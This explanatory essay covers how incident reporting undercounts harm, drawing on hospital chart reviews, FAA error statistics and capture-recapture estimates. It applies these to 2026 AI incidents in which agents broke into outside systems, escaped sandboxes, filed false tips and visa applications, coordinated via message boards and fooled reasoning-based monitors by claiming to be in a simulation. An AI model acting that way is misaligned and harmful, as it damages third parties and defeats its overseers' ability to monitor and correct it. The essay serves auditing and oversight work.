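Reading every page of a hospital chart takes too long, so reviewers look for triggers, which are signs that often appear after something has gone wrong. One example is a dose of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The Global Trigger Tool, from the non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement, lists about 50 triggers. A review goes like this:

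1. The hospital draws a random sample of recently discharged patients, typically 20 a month.
2. Two trained reviewers, usually nurses, separately go through each chart looking only for triggers. They stop after 20 minutes.
3. A reviewer who finds a trigger reads the surrounding notes to see whether the patient's care did any harm. Naloxone may mean that a nurse gave too much morphine, or that the patient arrived with a heroin overdose.
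4. The two reviewers compare their findings and settle any differences. A doctor then confirms each case of harm and rates its severity.
5. The hospital calculates the amount of harm per 1,000 patient-days. It can also look up each case in its incident reporting system.

Hospital staff write the charts too, so the charts aren't fully independent of them. But staff write them so that the next shift can treat the patient, and a nurse who would never report an overdose still has to record the naloxone given to treat it. Reviewers can't find harm that left no trace in the chart, and they sometimes disagree about whether the care or the disease was responsible for the harm they do find.

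Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) tried the tool at three large US hospitals with well-developed safety programmes, in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*. The trigger review of 795 charts found 354 harmful events. A method based on billing codes found 35, and the hospitals' reporting systems contained four.

The inspector general of the US health department arrived at a higher rate in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors reviewed the charts of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. The inspectors then asked the hospitals which of the harmful events were in their reporting systems, and the answer was about 14%. Hospital administrators said that staff would not have thought of 62% of the events as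 reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't on this occasion. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

Immunity or a shorter form would do little about the 62%, because the staff didn't think there was anything to report. A list of examples of what to report might help more. An engineer who sees a stray connection as a normal nuisance of testing is making the same judgment as a nurse who sees a bedsore as a normal result of illness.

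In 2025 the same office published *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, which put the captured share at about half, compared with 14% in the earlier study. The two studies may not have counted the same things as captured, so it's hard to say how much staff reporting has increased.

Researchers have long objected to treating the number of reports as a measure of safety. In *The frustrating case of incident-reporting systems* (2008), Kaveh Shojania argues that this number can't serve as a rate because nobody knows how many incidents happened or how many could have happened. Carl Macrae's *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) adds that health care borrowed incident reporting from aviation but focused on collecting many reports, even though reports are mainly useful for drawing attention to unfamiliar risks that someone should then investigate. On that view, one report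 of agents leaving each other messages in a software store could be more useful than 500 reports of a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours.

A regulator will therefore encourage silence if it praises the company with the fewest reports, and trivial reports if it praises the company with the most. In either case, it needs the second record to know what behavior it is praising.

### The year controllers' errors rose by half

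Air traffic control is a good test because some facilities had a second record and others did not. The FAA had introduced a confidential programme, separate from NASA's, that let controllers report their own mistakes without punishment. Recorded operational errors, in which a controller lets aircraft get closer together than the rules allow, then rose 53%, from 1,234 in the 2009 fiscal year to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting, through the new programme and through software that had begun to detect errors around airports.

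*FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013) disputes part of this explanation. The centres that guide aircraft at high altitude had used automatic detection for years, so controllers' willingness to report their own errors should have made little difference to the centres' figures. Yet errors at these centres rose 39%, from 353 to 489. The auditors concluded that some of the national increase came from controllers making more errors.

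Another part of the national increase in errors came from a change of definition. Southern California's approach controllers had permission to let aircraft landing side by side fly closer together than usual. The FAA's safety oversight office withdrew that permission in 2010 because it considered the practice unsafe, and it reclassified 147 landings as errors, although the pilots and controllers had done nothing differently. Those landings account for 23% of the increase.

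Excluding the 147 landings, errors outside the high-altitude centres rose from 881 to 1,251, or 42%. That is barely more than the 39% rise at the centres, where software was already monitoring for errors. If controllers elsewhere had become much more honest, the gap should have been wider. However, the two kinds of facility handle different traffic, and the centres may also have recorded more errors that the software couldn't detect. The auditors mention that the FAA had become stricter about controllers who fail to correct a pilot who repeats an instruction incorrectly.

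The timing also counts against the FAA's explanation. The programme reached every facility only in October 2010, just after the year in which errors jumped, and the total for the following year was almost unchanged at 1,895. But the 2009 total was unusually low. The 2010 total was 53% higher than in 2009, but 42% higher than the average for 2006 to 2009.

In *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Advancing Safety Oversight Initiatives* (Guzzetti, 2013), the official responsible for the audit told the Senate that the reason for the increases was unknown. That seems right, because although the centres' figures make it very unlikely that reporting explains everything, nobody can tell how much of the rest comes from honesty, better radar replays or worse controlling.

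About half of the controllers' confidential event reports described something missing from the FAA's quality assurance database. Facility managers didn't know about these events, and the official count may have left them out. So the programme got controllers to report events without making sure that the FAA counted them. Guzzetti adds that the committees reviewing the reports did not contact a facility even when they believed its managers were unaware of an event.

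That reticence is understandable, because managers who hear about an error they didn't know about can often guess which controller reported it. But a committee could publish a yearly total of events that appeared only in confidential reports, which would show readers that the official count was too low without identifying anyone.

Automatic detection has gaps too, because most of the events it records may go unexamined. At airports, the FAA investigated a software alert only if the aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance from each other. Where the rule was three miles, it would not investigate an alert for two aircraft 2.2 miles apart. The FAA had also moved investigations from more than 300 local facilities to three regional offices with 16 investigators in all.

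The reporting rate can also change over time, which makes long trends hard to interpret. Reported collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the US rose from 1,770 in 1990 to 9,463 in 2012. A 2009 study for the FAA estimated that people reported 39% of collisions. If that rate still held in 2012, there were about 24,000 collisions that year. There could have been as many in 1990 if people reported 7% of them then. As Guzzetti points out, nobody can tell whether collisions increased or people reported a larger share of them without an estimate of the reporting rate for both years.

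### When a low count becomes a target

The FAA moved investigations away from local facilities partly because managers at Dallas/Fort Worth had hidden controllers' errors. Investigations in 2005 and 2008 found that the managers had deliberately recorded these errors as pilots' mistakes or as "non-events", which reduced the number counted against the facility. After the first investigation, the FAA promised that errors would no longer go unreported, but its checks still failed to uncover the practice.

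Relabelling an event as a pilot's mistake is more convenient for a manager than hiding it. If someone later finds the radar recording, the manager has already filed a report and can defend the choice of category as a matter of judgement.

In August 2011, controllers in Charlotte, North Carolina, cleared 157 take-offs and landings on a runway while part of a broken-down airliner stuck out into its protected area. The FAA first counted these as runway incursions, then decided that they didn't meet the definition and that safety had not suffered. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General calculated that including them would have raised the apparently flat total for 2011 by about 9%. The 157 clearances were arguably a single prolonged mistake. But the FAA both chose the definition and answered for the total, so outsiders had no particular reason to trust its choice.

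Some targets reward extra reports instead. The FAA's measure for 2011 was the number of high-risk events per 1,000 losses of separation (cases in which aircraft got too close). The goal was 20 and the result was 24.5. If controllers had reported another 225 minor cases for every 1,000, the FAA would have met its goal with the same number of high-risk events.

Money can have the same effect as a target. In October 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra for treating certain complications that patients acquired in hospital, such as infections from catheters. Hospitals report which conditions a patient had on arrival, so a hospital can keep the extra payment by recording that the patient already had the infection.

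In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati (2019) looked for infections caught in hospital but reported as pre-existing. They compared states with stricter and looser rules on reporting harmful events, and identified hospitals whose mix of acquired and pre-existing infections made little medical sense. They estimate that more than 10,000 of about 60,000 yearly claims for pre-existing infections were for infections caught in hospital. They can't tell fraud from sloppy records, and their estimate depends on the states being otherwise comparable.

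Records kept for a purpose other than billing can show whether patients became safer. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) used figures that infection-control staff collect separately from bills. It found no measurable effect of the new payment rule on infection rates across 398 hospitals. If billing records had shown a sharp fall in infections over the same years, most of that fall would have come from changes in how hospitals recorded them.

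Regulators can look for relabelling by also counting reports in neighbouring categories. Suppose an AI company's "security incidents" fall from 30 to 10 in the year after a new fine is introduced, while its "test misconfigurations" rise from 20 to 40. The total is still 50, so someone should read the 40 misconfiguration reports to check whether any were security incidents. OpenAI treated the German wiki takeover as a research finding, which shows that other labels are available even to a company with no target to meet.

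### Estimating what neither record shows

An audit also misses things. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals two incomplete counts have both missed. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

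For AI incidents, staff reports can be the first catch and a log audit the second. Suppose staff report 60 incidents in a year and the audit finds 50, of which 15 are the same. Staff had reported 15 of the audit's 50, so their reporting rate is about 30%. If 60 reports are 30% of all incidents, there were about 200:

total = (60 × 50) / 15 = 200

The two lists together contain 95 different incidents, so about 105 of the estimated 200 appear on neither. That estimate is very uncertain because the lists share only 15 incidents. A standard calculation gives a range of roughly 130 to 260 for the total.

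The formula assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. That is seldom true, because some incidents are obvious to everyone. Suppose there were really 350 incidents, as follows:

| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Reported by staff | 30 (60%) | 30 (10%) | 60 |
| Found by the audit | 20 (40%) | 30 (10%) | 50 |
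| On both lists | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The totals are the same as before, so the regulator would again estimate 200 incidents and a 30% reporting rate. In fact there were 350 incidents, and only 17% were reported. Most of the overlap comes from the obvious cases, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

If the regulator can sort incidents by how easy they are to spot, it can apply the formula to each group. Here that gives the correct totals of (30 × 20) / 12 = 50 obvious incidents and (30 × 30) / 3 = 300 subtle ones. In practice, an overlap of three is too small to rely on, and sorting incidents takes judgement, so the simple estimate is best treated as a minimum when staff and auditors notice the same kinds of incident.

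The estimate can also be too high. If staff mainly report what users complain about and auditors mainly look for break-ins, the lists will hardly overlap, even if each is nearly complete for its own kind of incident. Matching errors also raise the estimate. If the auditors fail to match five of the 15 shared incidents because the dates differ, the estimate rises from 200 to 300.

False alarms inflate the estimated number of incidents but don't change the reporting rate. If 12 of the 60 staff reports turn out to be false, the estimated total falls to (48 × 50) / 15 = 160, but the reporting rate is still 15 out of 50. A regulator that mainly wants to know how much goes unreported can therefore use that rate without checking every staff report, as long as it has confirmed the incidents in the audit.

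No version of the formula covers incidents that neither method could ever detect. If a company keeps no log of a product and its users can't tell that anything went wrong, the product's incidents won't appear on either list.

### What the look-back audits of 2026 found

A look-back audit is a search of old records for incidents that nobody reported at the time. Anthropic began one on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had found its first three intrusions by the end of the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in the files for about three months. Anthropic concedes that both it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

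That first search was quick, but it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant files and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the one with the January intrusion. The much wider scan that followed found the same four intrusions and, according to Anthropic, nothing else of similar or greater severity.

The two searches don't show that the list is complete, because they weren't independent. The same company designed both to look for the same kind of event, and by the second it knew what the first had missed. The first search found three incidents, the second found four, and three were on both lists, so capture-recapture would estimate a total of (3 × 4) / 3 = 4, but only by assuming independence. Finding the four again is also a weak test. A scan that detects half of such intrusions would find all four about 6% of the time, so this one probably detects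 more than half. But a scan that detects 80% would find all four 41% of the time, so the result can't rule out a scan that misses one in five.

In late September Anthropic discovered other incidents, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the 20 visa applications on the State Department's live website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model filed one application in May and 19 in August, and that the department processed none of them. These discoveries came within weeks of the earlier result, "nothing of similar severity". They don't contradict it, because a web form is less serious than a break-in, but they show that a search's result depends heavily on its criteria and that this one didn't rule out less serious incidents.

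None of these incidents came to light through ordinary reporting. Unless Anthropic had quietly dealt with others as they happened, its reporting rate for such events was close to zero. It's less clear whether anyone had noticed something and not reported it. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asks whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether the network logs existed, and whose job it was to read them. The office complains that Anthropic did not answer the first question when members of Congress asked it in August.

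Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, weeks before agents used one to coordinate the Hugging Face attack. They describe this as one of several missed chances. A search of the logs alone would have found the agent's messages but not shown that a team had seen them, so an audit also has to look at what staff wrote to each other.

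OpenAI's own look-back is much larger. It covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). AI systems pick out possible cases and people examine them. The company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September and expected to notify more.

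That figure may include cases that weren't break-ins, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't establish whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, according to TechSpot. This low threshold for telling outsiders will have led some recipients to spend time on a false alarm. It seems the right choice here, since each organisation gets one notice about its own systems and knows better than OpenAI which of its files are public.

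Two months after disclosing the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was still trying to establish everything its agents had done, even with these resources, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). That day the company announced that agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, but it declined to say when this had happened.

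Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI's idea of what to look for changed. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models resorting to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. A search for security breaches would cover stolen passwords and hacked servers but miss a model that invented missing data or hid a mistake, although the underlying fault might be the same.

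Broader searches produce larger numbers. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. Some of the testing was meant to provoke misbehaviour, some of the models' attempts failed, and most cases had done no known harm. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it couldn't solve any other way. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts.

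A total like this means little without the number of runs and a description of the search. A developer that runs ten times as many tests, or reads ten times as many logs, will find more incidents than an equally safe competitor. It may also suffer for having looked. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications, and the White House task force responded by calling the activity "fraudulent" and demanding that the company compensate for any harm. The task force made no such statement about developers that had never searched their logs. A regulator can reduce this disadvantage by requiring every developer to search and publishing how much each one searched next to how much it found.

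Most developers and testing firms can't spend $500,000 a day, but they can learn about common failures without reading every run. A random sample of 1,000 runs would turn up about 15 examples of a behaviour that occurs 1.5% of the time. However, the three intrusions that Anthropic first found involved only six of about 141,000 runs, and a random sample of 1,000 of those runs would miss all six about 96% of the time. Random samples are therefore good for estimating how often an agent ignores its instructions, but they are unlikely to catch intrusions this rare.

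### Who holds the records, and what an auditor would need

Inspectors have the legal power to see hospital charts and radar recordings, which show what happened to patients and aircraft. Most records of what an AI agent did, however, belong to the company that would look bad if outsiders read them.

| Record | Usual holder | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | Developer | Each action, with the model's stated reasons | The model's account of its reasons may be wrong |
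| Network log | Developer, testing firm or cloud provider | Every connection to an outside system | Someone may have deleted it or never kept it |
| Staff messages | Developer | Who noticed a problem, and when | People may avoid writing things down |
| Computing bills | Developer or cloud provider | Runs missing from the list of transcripts | No information about behaviour |
| Outside website's records | The organisation that the agent contacted | Contacts that the developer missed or concealed | Often no sign of whose agent it was |

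The weakness of transcripts has shown up in practice. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its old incidents, those that rely on the model's written reasoning missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. An auditor who uses AI to read transcripts could repeat this mistake across 9.2 million of them. A network log records connections to real addresses regardless of what the model wrote.

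Companies should also keep the raw records, not only the alerts. The Next Web explains that Anthropic could search its contractors' conversations for dangerous content afterwards only because it still had the raw transcripts. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance calls for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs. This matters most for an outside audit, since an auditor can't otherwise know whether records showing few incidents in a month were altered later.

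Outside websites keep records that a developer can't edit. For example, the Philadelphia police found a false tip from Claude in their website's records after Anthropic told them about it, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The record had existed since July, but nobody had a reason to look at it.

The German wiki's public history was more informative. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that roughly half of the agents' accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped them, but it gives an investigator a date to ask about, which the company would not have to include in a report of its own.

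Developers could make such records far more useful by giving a trusted body the internet addresses and account names that their agents use. Website owners could then search their logs for those addresses and names. Suppose a group of owners volunteered and found 40 cases in which a developer's agents had got around a restriction, and the developer had already told them about ten. Its reporting rate for that kind of incident would be about 25%, and the count of 40 wouldn't depend on what the developer chose to report. The volunteers might not be typical, because organisations with good monitoring are more likely to take part. Criminals could also imitate the addresses or account names if the list leaked.

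For everything that happened inside the company, an auditor needs access. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed its staff to share confidential information. The investigation was to last eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agreed. These are generous terms for a voluntary arrangement, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs. Still, the company chose its investigator and could refuse an extension. An auditor working for a regulator should have at least the following by right:

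- **A complete list of runs.** Anthropic's first search failed because it left out transcripts that belonged in it. An auditor can compare the list with computing bills to see whether any large runs are missing.
- **The choice of sample.** The auditor should pick which transcripts and network logs to read, including some that the company's own filters did not flag.
- **Interviews without reprisals.** Engineers know which odd events people talked about and never wrote up. After OpenAI's dismissal of a researcher who says the company objected to how he dealt with METR, many will want written permission to answer.
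- **Freedom to publish the totals.** These should include how many records the auditor searched and what share of planted cases the search found.

The last item matters because reading unflagged transcripts reveals little about rare incidents. Anthropic's first filter set aside about 472 million transcripts. If an auditor read 10,000 of these at random and found no incidents, the true share could still be as high as three in 10,000, or about 140,000 incidents. Planting is much more efficient. If the auditor adds 100 realistic intrusions before the first filter and the whole process finds 90, it probably misses about a tenth of intrusions like those. It may miss a far larger share of the kinds the auditor did not think to plant. The best chance of discovering those is still through an outsider's records or an employee who is willing to talk.
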